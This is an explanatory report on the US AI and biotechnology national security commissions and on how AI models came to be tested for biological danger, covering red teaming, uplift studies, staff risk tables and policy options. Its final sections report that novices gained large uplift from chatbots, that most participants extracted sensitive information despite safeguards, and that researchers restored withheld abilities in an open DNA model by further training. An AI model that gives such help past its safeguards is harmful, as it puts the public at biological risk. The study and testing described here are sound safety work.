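# The US National Security Commissions on AI and on Biotechnology, and the Testing of AI Models for Biological Danger

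## What were the two commissions, and what counts as testing a model?

The US Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) and the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB) as temporary expert bodies, each to advise it on a new technology and its bearing on defense. The AI commission ran from 2018 to 2021 under Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. Senator Todd Young of Indiana chairs the biotechnology commission, which dates from 2022 and published its main report in April 2025. Both commissions examined the overlap between AI and biology. AI systems that handle biological data or answer questions about biology may speed up the search for medicines, but they may also help someone who wants to cause an outbreak. Over the same years, AI companies, research groups and governments began to test AI models for that danger.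 How much the commissions had to do with this testing depends partly on their powers and partly on what counts as testing.

### Advice without authority

US law does not define a congressional commission. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Commissions* (2026) uses a working definition of an independent body with several members, at least some of them appointed by legislators, that Congress sets up for a limited time to advise it and report to it. By that definition, Congress has created 174 commissions since 1989. Their members are usually subject experts and current or former officials, who typically hold hearings, gather research, visit sites and write a report.

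Congressional commissions like these two can make recommendations but cannot carry them out, and Congress usually has no duty even to reply. A regulatory commission such as the Securities and Exchange Commission, by contrast, writes binding rules and punishes those who break them. Congress can give a commission's recommendations more force, as it did when it had to close military bases and arranged for the commissions' lists to take effect automatically unless it passed a resolution rejecting them whole. Neither the AI commission nor the biotechnology commission had a similar arrangement. The Congressional Research Service notes that critics suspect legislators create commissions to avoid blame, taking credit for attention to a hard subject while somebody else takes a position on it. Defenders usually reply that a commission can spend years on one problem, and that Congress accepts a report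 from both parties more easily.

The section of law that founded the biotechnology commission, reproduced in NSCEB's *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology* (2023), lets the commission ask any federal agency for information, borrow staff from the departments, hire consultants and accept gifts other than money. The Secretary of Defense has to cooperate with it. But nothing in the section lets the commission subpoena a company, issue a rule or demand access to a privately owned AI model.

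### Why the defense bill

Congress created each commission in a few pages of a defense authorization act, the yearly law that sets US defense policy. Most bills in Congress fail, but legislators treat this one as a "must pass" bill, in the words of McGuireWoods Consulting's *BIOSECURE Act Included in the National Defense Authorization Act* (2025). Members therefore attach proposals to it that would struggle alone. The version that the House approved in December 2025, by 312 votes to 112, included a separate act on federal dealings with foreign biotechnology suppliers.

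The bill also ties a commission to the legislators who write it, the members of the House and Senate Armed Services Committees. For the biotechnology commission, Congress let the four senior members of those committees fill eight of the twelve seats. A commission created by a defense bill therefore has natural sponsors for adding its proposals to a later one, and both commissions worked with that in mind. The AI commission drafted legislative text for Congress to use. After its final report, according to Defense Daily's *NSCAI To Spend Next Six Months Helping Implement Recommendations From Final Report*, it turned to getting specific proposals into the next defense act. NSCEB's *Interim Report* (2023) likewise has an appendix of proposed legislative text. This route probably favors Pentagon programs over duties on private AI companies, which fit less easily into a defense bill.

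| | AI commission | Biotechnology commission |
|---|---|---|
| Founding law | Section 1051, defense authorization act for fiscal 2019 (August 2018) | Section 1091, defense authorization act for fiscal 2022 (December 2021) |
| Mandate | Advance AI for US national security and defense needs | Review emerging biotechnology as it bears on the Defense Department |
| Working life | Began work March 2019; dissolved October 1, 2021 | Members named March 2022; authority ends December 31, 2026 |
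| Final report | March 2021 | April 8, 2025 |
| Chair | Eric Schmidt | Todd Young (since September 2024) |
| Seats | 15, with no sitting legislators | 12, of which 11 are now filled; four members are legislators |
| Executive director | Yll Bajraktari | Caitlin Frazer |

Congress appointed twelve of the AI commission's fifteen members, the Secretary of Defense two and the Secretary of Commerce one, according to Homeland Security Today. Most came from technology companies, research institutes and former defense posts, and they included people from Amazon's cloud business, Oracle, Microsoft and Google. In January 2019, *Is $10 million and 22 months enough to shape the future of artificial intelligence?*, an article on the defense news site C4ISRNET, gave its budget as $10 million and its closing date as October 2020, but the commission ran a year longer.

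Unlike the AI commission, the biotechnology commission includes four sitting members of Congress, two from each party and two from each chamber, who can introduce its recommendations as bills. The other seven members, according to NSCEB's *About the Commissioners*, come from industry, universities and the defense and intelligence agencies. They include Schmidt, who also served on the AI commission. The work went more slowly than Congress had planned. The law took effect in late January 2022, but the heads of the Armed Services Committees did not announce the first eight members until March, Inside Defense reported, and the committees did not choose a chair until that December. The final report was due within two years under the original law but took more than three. By then the commission had held over 1,800 consultations, according to CSIS's *Understanding the National Security Commission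 on Emerging Biotechnology Report*.

As of early December 2026, the biotechnology commission is still working. The original law would have closed it in October 2026, eighteen months after its final report. A bill of October 2024, which BillSponsor's *BioTech Innovation and National Security Continuation Act* reproduces, proposed December 31, 2026 instead, and the commission gave the same date in its September 2026 newsletter. The commission released a paper on fertilizer supply on October 15, as Bergeson (2026) describes in *NSCEB Publishes Paper on How Biotechnology Can Secure America's Fertilizer Supply*, and NSCEB's *News & Resources* page lists a November newsletter.

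### What Congress asked them to look at

Congress told each commission to consider how its technology could "comprehensively address the national security and defense needs of the United States". The two mandates also list similar topics: American competitiveness, ways to keep a technological advantage, foreign investment and cooperation, the workforce, ethics, and data. Both are clear examples of the defense framing, which treats AI and biology mainly as a contest with rival states, above all China, over advantage and protection.

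Both lists include danger, but as a military matter. The AI commission had to consider the risks of AI in military use, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *Defense Authorization Act Creates New Commission* (2018). The biotechnology commission had to consider risks from "advances in military employment of biotechnology" and standards for what the law calls digital biosecurity. Neither list mentions a private person misusing a commercial product. The biotechnology commission's section does not contain the words "artificial intelligence", only "associated technologies". Its last clause lets the commission consider any other matter it thinks relevant to national security, so the commissioners were free to take up the testing of AI models, though Congress had not told them to.

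The AI commission closed in October 2021, thirteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public and before most legislators had used a language model.

### Two kinds of AI system, two ways of probing them

A language model is an AI system trained on text that answers in ordinary language; ChatGPT is the best-known product built on one. A biological design tool is an AI system trained on biological data, such as the sequences of proteins or genes, and most of its users are specialists. One tool might predict a protein's shape, while another might propose a new protein for a drug. The worry about language models is that they could help a person with little training understand what they would otherwise get wrong. Design tools are of little use to that person, but they could let an expert make something not found in nature. *Deterrence by Resilience*, the August 2026 study from Harvard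 by Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, therefore covers the biological risks of general-purpose models and the governance of biological tools in separate parts. The distinction is becoming less clear, since general models increasingly read biological data and can operate the specialist tools.

Red teaming means having people act as adversaries to see what they can make a system do. The term comes from military exercises, in which a "red" team plays the enemy. For a language model, biologists might spend weeks trying to get harmful help from it and get around its refusals. The method is good at finding weaknesses nobody had thought of. Its results are hard to interpret, though, because a model that only repeats what is in any university library does not add to the danger.

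An uplift study addresses that by giving two groups the same task, letting only one use the model, and measuring the difference. In January 2024 OpenAI published one with a hundred participants, half of them biologists with doctorates and half students. Some had only the internet and others had the internet plus GPT-4, and graders scored their answers to tasks related to biological threats. The people with GPT-4 did slightly better, by a margin too small to rule out chance. Such studies are expensive, the groups are small, and the tasks only approximate the real ones, which nobody can run. A null result also applies only to the model tested, and newer models come out every few months.

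### Model testing and assurance testing

Model testing here means checking, before or after an AI model's release, whether it could help someone cause biological harm. Red teaming and uplift studies are both forms of it, and the OpenAI study is an example. Government documents use very similar words for a different activity, assurance testing, which checks whether an AI system the government itself uses is reliable and resists attack. For example, before relying on software that picks out vehicles in drone footage, the Army would want to know whether it still works in fog and whether an enemy could fool it with paint. Assurance testing was important to the AI commission, whose *Draft Final Report* (NSCAI, 2021) has a full chapter on it, "Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems".

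Assurance testing looks for ways a system could fail its owner, while model testing looks for what a malicious user could do to others with a system that works perfectly. A model can do well on one and badly on the other. Improvement on the first may even make the second worse, because a more accurate and dependable assistant is also more useful to a poisoner. A law on "AI testing", or even "AI red teaming", is therefore weak evidence of concern about biological misuse until one has checked which kind it orders. Much of the case for crediting the commissions with model testing depends on this distinction.

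Gene synthesis screening is a third, separate practice. Companies that make DNA to order check the sequence and the customer, whether or not AI helped design the sequence.

### Who else was in the room

In this report, the safety community means the loose set of researchers, laboratory teams and funders who work on catastrophic risk from advanced AI. It includes the safety staff of companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and outside evaluation groups such as METR. Many of its members worry most about AI systems that escape human control, and they took up biology because they saw it as one of the clearest ways AI could contribute to a very large number of deaths.

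Biosecurity organizations came to the subject from work on biological threats. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security dates from 1998 and the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) from 2001, and both worked on epidemics and biological weapons long before there were chatbots to test for biological danger. Their concerns include natural outbreaks and laboratory accidents, which may not involve AI.

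AI safety and biosecurity overlap because they share funders and an interest in rare events that could kill millions. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the largest funder of AI safety work, has for years also been a leading funder of biosecurity, including at Johns Hopkins and NTI. Some people have moved between the fields. Jason Matheny, a member of the AI commission, worked on biosecurity before becoming the founding director of a Georgetown University policy center that began with Open Philanthropy money. So it is not possible to treat "national security people" and "safety people" as separate groups and ask which one did the work.

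### The counterfactual question

A counterfactual is what would have happened had one cause been absent. The one considered here removes the safety community and keeps the defense framing, the commissions, the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the AI companies' ordinary commercial caution. The questions are whether anyone would then have tested AI models for biological danger and, if so, how much later the testing would have begun and what form it would have taken.

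Whether testing would have happened, when, and in what form are separate questions. Some testing might well have come anyway, after a scare or a worrying intelligence report, but two or three years later. It might also have come on time but looked nothing like what exists now, such as a classified program that examined Chinese models for what a hostile state could do with them and left American products alone. Form includes who does the testing, whether it happens before release, whether the public sees the results, and whether a bad result can stop a product.

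The counterfactual also depends on how much is removed. If only the people who work on AI risk are removed, the biosecurity organizations keep their own experts and access to Congress. If the shared funders are removed too, much of that expertise is also lost. The defense framing is much harder to support under the second test, so a confident answer to the counterfactual is not worth much unless it specifies which test it uses.

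## What did the AI commission say about biology?

The AI commission's final report of March 2021 opens with a list of five threats, and biology is the fifth. NSCAI's *Emerging Threats in the AI Era*, the official summary of the report's first chapter, lists the other four as AI-made propaganda, the harvesting of personal data, faster cyber attacks and attacks on AI systems. The commissioners believed that adversaries had already used these against the United States or soon would.

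Their passage on biology is short. They wrote that COVID-19 had reminded the world how dangerous a highly contagious pathogen can be, and that AI may help someone engineer one "for lethality or to target a genetic profile". They called such a pathogen "the ultimate range and reach weapon". They also worried that AI could enhance human bodies and intelligence.

The sentence about the pathogen could apply equally to a government laboratory or an embittered graduate student. In the next paragraph, the commissioners pointed to America's competitors, writing that they would probably take more risks and care less about bioethical norms. They then discussed China and BGI, a Chinese genetics company formerly called the Beijing Genomics Institute. They wrote that BGI's stores of genetic data, together with China's collection of such data around the world, would make China "a formidable competitor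 in the bio realm".

The commission recommended that the government update the National Biodefense Strategy, the federal plan for dealing with outbreaks and biological attacks, to include "a wider vision of biological threats". Its examples were human enhancement, the malicious use of genetic data, and the ways a competitor might exploit a lead in biotechnology. It also recommended that US officials warn of the dangers of foreign actors obtaining personal genetic information, and draw particular attention to BGI's links with the Chinese government.

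The remedies only loosely match the threat. The examples given for the wider strategy do not include the AI-designed pathogen, the most frightening item in the passage, possibly because the 2018 strategy then in force already covered deliberate attacks. Neither remedy involves examining an AI system, whether a language model or a biological design tool.

### How genetic data became the worry

The commission's first reports, in 2019, left out epidemics. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, three groups concerned with catastrophic risk, complained about this in their *Comments on the National Security Implications of Artificial Intelligence and Associated Technologies* (September 2020).

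By then COVID-19 had led the commissioners to start a series of white papers on pandemics. The first, in May 2020, dealt with privacy and ethics in software being built to fight the virus. The third, in June, was *The role of AI technology in pandemic response and preparedness* (2020), which Jason Matheny, the commissioner with a background in biosecurity, wrote with three others. Its fourth recommendation was for more global cooperation on "smart disease surveillance", which means using AI to spot outbreaks early.

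In the white paper, the commission's executive director also wrote that a worse threat than COVID-19 could come from "a pathogen engineered for lethality and deployed as a weapon", a passage that GCRI, FLI and CHAI later quoted to the commission. AI has no part in making the weapon in that sentence. Nine months later, the final report used almost the same phrase, but with AI as the means of engineering the pathogen.

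NSCAI's *Interim Report and Third Quarter Recommendations* (October 2020) explains how AI and biology are connected. Scientists could read DNA cheaply and had begun to edit it, but they understood far less of it than they could read. Sequencing one human genome cost about $50 million in 2003 and under $600 by 2020, and researchers expected that up to two billion genomes might have been sequenced by 2025. One genome has about three billion base pairs, the chemical units that carry DNA's information, so nobody can find the patterns by eye. Machine learning can find them if it has enough genomes and enough facts about the people they came from. It could then work out which genes go with which traits and how genes affect one another.

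If that is right, data is the scarce resource, and the country with the most of it will probably understand human biology first, for medicine or for harm. The commissioners thought China had the advantage because its government cared less about privacy. BGI built and runs China's national gene bank. By the end of June 2020 it had supplied more than 35 million COVID-19 test kits to 180 countries and built 58 testing laboratories in 18 of them, which potentially gave it access to genetic data from abroad. The commissioners compared BGI to Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment that Washington regards as a security risk.

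Four of the October report's 66 recommendations concern biotechnology, and three of them follow from this argument:

- The government should treat leadership in biotechnology as a matter of national security and expand its own collections of genetic data, such as the All of Us research program, so that American scientists depend less on Chinese databases.
- Security agencies should give biology more attention and treat Chinese advances as a priority.
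- Senior officials should run a publicity campaign about BGI and about Chinese research that breaks ethical norms.

The fourth recommendation proposes that the United States work with all nations, including competitors, on using AI to monitor disease, an idea carried over from Matheny's white paper. The commission therefore saw biology as an area for cooperation as well as competition. But in this recommendation AI is only a help, and the danger comes from nature.

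The commissioners moved the subject to Chapter 16 of the final report, on technologies associated with AI, and in the first chapter they refer readers there for more biotechnology proposals. Outside readers understood the biology proposals much as the October reasoning suggests. One commentary in War on the Rocks cited them in an argument about the risk of losing biotechnology leadership to China, with BGI as its example.

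NSCAI changed little in the biology passage between the draft of January 2021 and the final report in March, and the one clear change was to focus it more on China. The first chapter of the draft had the same sentence about the engineered pathogen, but only one of the two remedies, the wider biodefense strategy. NSCAI added the warning about BGI, already among the October proposals, to the chapter after January. The draft also warned of being "surprised" in ten years' time by a biotechnology Huawei, and a passage on Russia cited its use of the nerve agent Novichok. The official summary of the final chapter omits the Huawei line, but NTD's *US Urged to Boost AI Weapons to Counter China's Rise* quotes it from the full report.

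### What the commission meant by red teams

In the same first chapter, NSCAI recommended that the government create dedicated red teams, which would spend their time "trying to break systems and make them violate rules for appropriate behavior". On a quick reading, this sounds very like model testing, and it fairly describes what people do today when they try to talk a chatbot into helping with something it should refuse. Anyone who wants to credit the commission with the idea of model testing will probably cite this sentence first.

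But the proposal comes under the fourth threat, which the commissioners called adversarial AI, not the fifth, biotechnology. They explained the term in a footnote: "Adversarial AI is about what can be done to AI systems." An enemy might feed a system an input that it misreads, corrupt the data it learns from, copy it, or exploit an ordinary software flaw. The commissioners' evidence was also about the security of AI systems. Only three of 28 organizations in one survey had the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems, and by one estimate less than one percent of AI research money went to AI security.

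The companion proposal shows that the red teams were meant to protect the government's own AI systems. The commissioners wanted a National AI Assurance Framework that analysts could use to sort "threats to government AI systems" and respond to them. Because few people had red-teaming skills, the Defense Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence would consider setting up shared groups of red-teamers. The commissioners cited a similar idea in a 2020 paper by Michèle Flournoy, a former senior Pentagon official, and colleagues, which called for a national red team that could mimic realistic enemy attacks. The chapter discusses commercial software as something the government buys, and in the section on data the commissioners asked the government to secure "its own AI systems (including commercial systems it acquires)". These proposals would not have covered a chatbot that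 a company sold only to the public.

The commission's other phrase for testing was "justified confidence". According to NSCAI's *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, the summary of the final report's seventh chapter, the phrase comes from an international engineering standard, which defines assurance as the grounds for such confidence. The commissioners argued that if AI systems often fail to work as designed, leaders will not adopt them, operators will not use them and Congress will not pay for them. The question for an official in charge of a system is "how much confidence in the machine is enough confidence?" MeriTalk's *Feds Offer Recommendations on Scaling AI* reported that one of the commissioners, Steve Chien of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, called justified confidence the critical issue in getting AI widely deployed.

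Testing in this chapter therefore means finding out whether a system will "perform as intended". The commissioners noted that image classifiers make two kinds of error, false alarms and misses, and that AI is often brittle near the limits of its abilities, which are hard to know in advance. They wanted the Defense Department to test continuously and to build new test ranges. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the Air Force, read the proposal the same way, as an instruction to the armed services to make testing a continuous part of developing, deploying and maintaining the systems they use.

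Two details in the chapter complicate this reading slightly, but neither overturns it. First, the commissioners wanted leaders and users to understand a system's limits so that they would not misuse it, and they wanted the government to hold people accountable when they did. But the misuse they had in mind was by officials using government systems. Second, the commissioners asked the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that would later house the government's testers of commercial models, to produce standards, metrics and tools for confidence in AI models. This proposal reached well beyond the Pentagon, because NIST was to work on it with industry and universities, but the metrics would still have served assurance testing.

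### Deriving the remedy from the threat

Model testing was not an obvious precaution against the threat the commissioners had in mind, so its absence was not an oversight. The first footnote in the opening chapter of NSCAI's final report describes a threat as something an adversary is able to do, paired with a vulnerability, that can lead to harm. By that definition, a remedy has to weaken the adversary's ability or close the vulnerability, so the right remedy depends on who the adversary is.

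If the adversary is a rival state with large genetic datasets, it has its own laboratories, trained biologists and AI models. The United States is vulnerable because Americans' genetic data can leave the country, American scientists rely on foreign databases, and security agencies pay little attention to these problems. The sensible responses are to protect the data, gather intelligence about the rival's laboratories and build up research at home. Testing an American chatbot would do almost nothing about this threat, since the rival does not need the chatbot and would not be stopped by its refusals.

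An adversary could also be a novice with a motive but little training, who asks a commercial chatbot for help. The novice's ability would come almost entirely from the chatbot, and the vulnerability is that a company has put it on sale before anyone has measured how much it would help such a person. Protecting genetic data would not help, because the novice doesn't need anyone's genome. Spies would be little help, because there may be no organization to watch. Somebody has to test the chatbot, preferably before its release, and the company has to add safeguards or hold it back if the results are bad.

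| | Rival state with large genetic datasets | Novice helped by a commercial chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the ability | Its own laboratories, experts and AI models | The company's product |
| Vulnerability | Genetic data leaves the country; agencies pay little attention | Nobody has measured what the product can do for a malicious user |
| Remedy | Data protection, intelligence, research at home | Testing the chatbot, then safeguards |
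| Who has to act | Government agencies | The company, or a government that can make it act |

The last row matters most for a defense commission. Federal agencies already do all the work in the middle column, or could with more money, and Congress can order it in a defense bill. The work in the right-hand column depends on a private company submitting to a test, which the AI commission had proposed no way to require.

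The defense framing could still have led to some kind of testing. A government that fears a rival's AI might also want to know what AI can do for a weapons program, and it could find out by testing the rival's models or by testing American ones as a stand-in. This would most naturally be a classified program that left American products alone. NSCAI did not propose even that. Its closest proposal was the October recommendation on leadership in biotechnology, which included money for forecasting future breakthroughs.

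The two columns also leave out a third adversary, the trained biologist with a biological design tool, who may have no state behind him. He arguably best fits the warning about a pathogen engineered for lethality. The remedies would include testing the design tools, limiting access to the most dangerous ones, and gene synthesis screening, since a design does no harm until somebody makes it. None of these appears among the four biotechnology recommendations of October 2020 or the remedies in the final report's first chapter.

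### Who saw the risk in 2021?

As far as chatbots go, it is unfair to blame the commission's report for failing to anticipate a product that came out twenty months later. Hardly anyone in 2021 thought of language models as a biological danger.

In the letter that opens the October 2020 report, Schmidt and his vice chairman, Robert Work, cited "an AI-powered text generator" that had recently written paragraphs a person might have written, as a sign of how fast AI was moving. This was almost certainly OpenAI's GPT-3, which had appeared a few months before. A few lines later they turned to adversaries who were using AI-made online personas to spread disinformation. The final report also links text generation with propaganda, the first threat on its list. Biology is the fifth, and the AI discussed there is software that analyzes genes. A text generator in 2020 could imitate a newspaper column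 but was unreliable on facts, so propaganda was the natural thing to fear from it.

GCRI, FLI and CHAI, which worked on the risk of AI catastrophes, did not connect AI and biology for the commission either, even though they had the quotation about an engineered pathogen in front of them. In their comment, they told the commission what they thought it had missed. They objected that American thinking about AI could not focus solely on rivalry between great powers. They warned about malicious use of new technologies by people outside any government, and they thought that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's, deserved particular attention because of its "tremendous risk and uncertainty".

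On biology, they asked for more money for AI in pandemic prevention and response, and for pandemics to have a place in the commission's main work. Their recommendation on red-teaming was for the Defense Department. They feared that military and political pressure would favor speed over safety, and they wanted the department to reward red-teaming and bug bounties, which are payments to outsiders who find flaws. They also wanted it to write AI safety standards into its purchasing. These assurance proposals are quite close to the commission's own. In September 2020, then, the safety community and the commission made much the same assumption, that AI would help people defend against disease.

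This evidence comes from one submission by three groups, and others may have been thinking further ahead in private or in journals the commission did not read. It still counts against any claim that the commission turned down advice to test language models for biological danger. AI companies and outside researchers ran the first such tests more than a year after the report.

The reply is weaker on the general idea that AI would put dangerous abilities into untrained hands, because the commissioners stated that idea themselves. In the introduction to the January 2021 draft, NSCAI observed that many machine-learning tools were public and "usable even for non-experts", and that many security uses of AI would need only modest resources and "good, but not great, expertise". The commissioners concluded that reckless use by rogue states, criminals or terrorists was becoming more likely. Their examples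 were fake videos, self-altering malware and cheap armed drones. Twenty-odd pages later, they discussed the pathogen that AI might help to engineer, with China as the adversary. They never applied their point about non-experts to pathogens.

The commissioners had less excuse with biological design tools than with chatbots, because these tools already existed and the October report described many of them. It covered software that finds mutations in DNA and software that predicts which compounds will make good drugs, and it mentioned a British team that had used AI to develop a candidate drug in under a year instead of the usual four and a half. A reader who believed both the warning about engineered pathogens and this account of the tools might reasonably have asked whether anyone should check the tools for misuse, and Matheny, a member of the commission, was well placed to ask.

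Even so, a recommendation to test design tools would have been hard to write in 2021. Many came from university laboratories that gave the software away, so there was often no company to submit to a test and no sale at which to hold one. There was also no agreed measure of what made such a tool dangerous.

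## What did the biotechnology commission's staff say about AI in 2023 and 2024?

The biotechnology commission held its first official meeting in April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, so unlike the AI commission, it worked while the public was using chatbots. It published five documents that deal with AI: the interim report of December 2023 and four two-page staff papers of January 2024. All five are in the National Academies' *Workshop Background Reading* (2024), a packet for an April 2024 workshop on AI and automated laboratories.

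The commissioners issued the interim report in their own name, but as a provisional statement. The staff wrote the four papers with "input" from commissioners, and the first three end with a notice that they do not necessarily represent the commission's official positions. In the fourth paper, on policy, the staff went slightly further and described the options as "ideas that the Commission is considering" as it works toward official recommendations. The papers are good evidence of how the commission's experts thought about AI in early 2024, but not of what the commission had decided.

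### AI in the interim report

In the interim report, the commissioners set out three lines of work: preparing the government for biotechnology, speeding up innovation, and protecting against misuse. They put AI mostly under innovation, as a form of "data analytics" for biology, with language models as one example among several. Their main example was software that predicts protein shapes, which helps companies design drugs. They wrote that other parts of the government had already examined the promises and risks of AI in depth, but that they were interested in policies that would help experts adopt it responsibly.

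The commissioners were exploring whether these tools raised national security concerns. In their one sentence on safeguards, they wrote that advanced computing systems could be misused and that the commission needed to understand which protections "could or should be adopted". In the chapter on misuse, they went beyond the military risks in their mandate and named "non-state actors" and accidents as sources of harm. They were also studying how new technology might lower the barriers to making a biological weapon. But there they wrote about "emerging technologies" in general, and the measures they discussed included screening DNA orders and monitoring wastewater for outbreaks, but not testing AI models.

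All the draft bills in the appendix concern agriculture or the regulation of biotechnology products. BGI appears again in a passage on how China combines genetic data from around the world, much as the AI commission had described it.

### Too little AI as a risk

In their first paper, an introduction to the subject, the staff listed three "key risks" where AI meets biotechnology. The first was failing to take advantage of AI, which could delay discoveries and cede ground to strategic competitors. The second was inaccurate output, which could waste time and money on failed experiments. The third was that someone might use AI to help create and spread a harmful biological agent.

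The staff numbered these risks without calling the numbers a ranking, and an introduction might reasonably start with the most likely one. But the first risk on their list is having too little AI. This follows from the defense framing, in which the United States can lose by being slow. If delay is a security risk, a safety test can weaken security as well as cost money, because a competitor may catch up while a developer is testing. The staff applied this reasoning in their policy paper, where they wanted any assessment of models to be quick.

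The other documents have a similar order. The commissioners discussed innovation before misuse, and the staff discussed promotion before oversight. In the second paper, the staff gave eleven examples of AI in biotechnology, all of them beneficial, from longer-lasting bread to cancer drugs.

Still, the staff took biological weapons seriously enough to write a whole paper on them. They admitted in its introduction that there was "very little quantitative study" of whether AI would help anyone create or use a harmful agent.

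### The risk table

The third paper, NSCEB's *Risks of AIxBio* (2024), contains the staff's main analysis. They proposed that policymakers judge risk by three factors: the type of tool, the skill of the person using it, and that person's intent. They put the first two in a table, which they adapted from an explainer by the Georgetown policy center that Jason Matheny had founded. Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, had drawn the same line between language models and design tools the year before. The risks in the table come to this:

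| | Language model | Biological design tool |
|---|---|---|
| Amateur | False belief that one knows enough to make a weapon | "None of concern currently" |
| Expert | "None of concern currently" | More harmful pathogens, or ones that escape screening; a small chance of creating something harmful by accident |

The staff thought that a chatbot could help an amateur by gathering and summarizing existing knowledge about pathogens, including known ways to misuse them. They listed this under "advantages", presumably meaning advantages to the user. The only risk they named was overconfidence. That is a strange choice, because an amateur whom a chatbot has taught well is more worrying than one who overestimates what he has learned from it and will probably fail.

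The staff also saw advantages for experts, who could use a chatbot to get tips on experiments that had gone wrong and ideas for new pathogens or toxins. They saw no risk of concern. These judgments are hard to reconcile, because help with inventing a pathogen is mostly useful to experts who intend harm. Perhaps the staff assumed that experts would have such ideas anyway.

The staff saw no risk from amateurs using design tools either, because an amateur probably couldn't use one without a deep knowledge of biology and computer science. Nearly all the danger in the table comes from experts using these tools. An expert could save research time by running only the experiments most likely to work. A malicious expert could use one to make a pathogen worse or harder to detect, and even a well-meaning expert might produce something harmful if the tool had learned from biased or incomplete data.

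Intent is not in the table. The staff discussed it separately and conceded that it is hard to determine.

The adversary in this analysis is a person with a certain level of skill, whereas the AI commission had written about a country with a certain amount of data. The staff did not mention China in the third paper. This analysis is the closest either commission came to the reasoning behind model testing, which starts with who is using a product and what it adds to their abilities.

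### Why the staff were not worried about chatbots

The staff wrote that, "at this time", language models "do not significantly increase the risk of the creation of a bioweapon". They gave two reasons. First, chatbots offer no information beyond what is already on the internet. A chatbot might quickly find a genetic change that helps a virus spread, but only because scientists had published it. Second, making such a change in a laboratory takes extensive hands-on training, which a chatbot cannot give. The staff cited a magazine article and a RAND report in support.

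The staff also weakened their judgment by acknowledging that most of what was known about AI tools in biotechnology came from researchers' demonstrations, and that "few empirical studies" measured the actual risk from particular models. They suggested that future policy or industry practice could set up safe and systematic ways to assess that risk. They also wanted developers to think about early guardrails before language models became more sophisticated.

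The argument about information has a gap, because a chatbot that provides only publicly available information might still help people learn faster, as a good tutor does. Only an uplift study can show whether that happens, and the few comparisons available at the time supported the staff. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026), a review of the field, summarizes the RAND exercise, in which attack plans made with a language model were not significantly more viable than plans made without one. OpenAI's study of GPT-4, also from January 2024, had a similar result. Seven months later, experts from OpenAI and RAND still held the same opinion, according to Axios' *AI biosecurity concerns prompt call for national rules* (2024), so the staff's judgment was not unusual for its time.

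The staff also saw how their assessment might go out of date. A future chatbot could operate design tools for people who could not run them alone. The staff thought this "still far from a reality", though one drug company had already announced such a system for its own employees.

### Eleven options, and one that resembles model testing

The fourth paper, NSCEB's *Policy Options for AIxBio* (2024), offers eleven options in three groups:

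- **Promotion** has seven. The government could standardize biological data, dedicate a supercomputer to biotechnology, start a pilot program to give researchers computing power, and build a network of laboratories that scientists operate remotely. It could also set up a consortium, a working group with close allies, and a Pentagon partnership to try out uses of AI in biotechnology.
- **Oversight** has two: guidance on publishing the code of potentially harmful models, including guardrails for public ones, and an independent group to assess the risks of models.
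- **Assessment** of future risk also has two. The intelligence agencies could report every year on emerging threats and countermeasures, and a new office could compare American biotechnology with that of rival countries.

Even the last group is partly about competition. The staff wanted the comparison with rivals so that the government could adjust its oversight of AI and avoid "ceding any competitive advantage".

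The independent group had the aim of model testing, not assurance testing, and was the closest that either commission had come to proposing it. Congress could authorize NIST, in consultation with the intelligence agencies, to establish and oversee the group. Experts from universities and industry who understood both biology and computer science would staff it. They would run risk assessments that varied with the type of model and the biological risk, and would have to work quickly and consistently so that the process did not "stifle innovation".

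The staff did not specify which models the group would test. They wrote of "AI models for biotechnology", which covers design tools and might also cover general chatbots with knowledge of biology. Going by their risk table, the group would have tested the design tools first. The staff also did not say whether the group would test models before or after release, what it would measure, or whether it would make the results public.

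The staff also did not explain how the group would get access to the models. The intelligence agencies would be consulted, perhaps because they know which threats are realistic, but the proposal contains no requirement that developers hand over models and no penalty for refusing. NIST sets standards and does not regulate companies, so a group under its supervision would have depended on developers' cooperation unless Congress added a requirement. The staff did not say what should happen after a bad result.

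How much this matters depends on the type of model. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that counted 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries. Of the 57 leading tools that its researchers examined closely, 82.5 percent had at least one open-source component, and 61.5 percent of those they classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source. The group could have downloaded such a tool without compelling anyone to provide it. But if tests had then shown that the tool was dangerous, no one could have recalled the copies already downloaded. Safeguards built into an open tool are also fragile. The developers of one model of DNA left viruses that infect humans out of its training data, and other researchers later restored a modest part of the missing ability by training it further.

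The company behind a commercial chatbot, by contrast, can add safeguards or hold the product back, so a test can change the outcome. But the group would have needed the company's permission to run a test before release. The group's lack of power to compel companies would therefore have mattered most for chatbots, which worried the staff least.

The Center for Health Security (2024) at Johns Hopkins and other outside experts responded to the options that April. In 2025 the commission recommended a new Commerce Department body to carry out safety evaluations, as Axios (2025) reported.

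### Did chatbots stay harmless?

Since January 2024, researchers have tested both of the staff's reasons. The results have gone against the claim that chatbots add nothing to what is already on the internet. They have given more support to the claim about laboratory skill, at least for the models of 2025.

The best evidence on information comes from Scale AI, a company that tests models and supplies training data, and SecureBio, a biosecurity organization. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave people with little experience of complex biology eight sets of problems to solve at a computer. Ten participants without a scientific background answered written questions over two months, alternating between the internet alone and the internet plus several leading language models. Another 47, who had technical training and could program,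 each worked either with or without the models, usually on a single long task. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

The novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (plausible range 2.6 to 6.9). They also outscored experts on three of the four problem sets for which the researchers had expert scores. These results suggest that chatbots add something beyond what the internet provides. Nearly 90 percent of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information from the models despite their safeguards.

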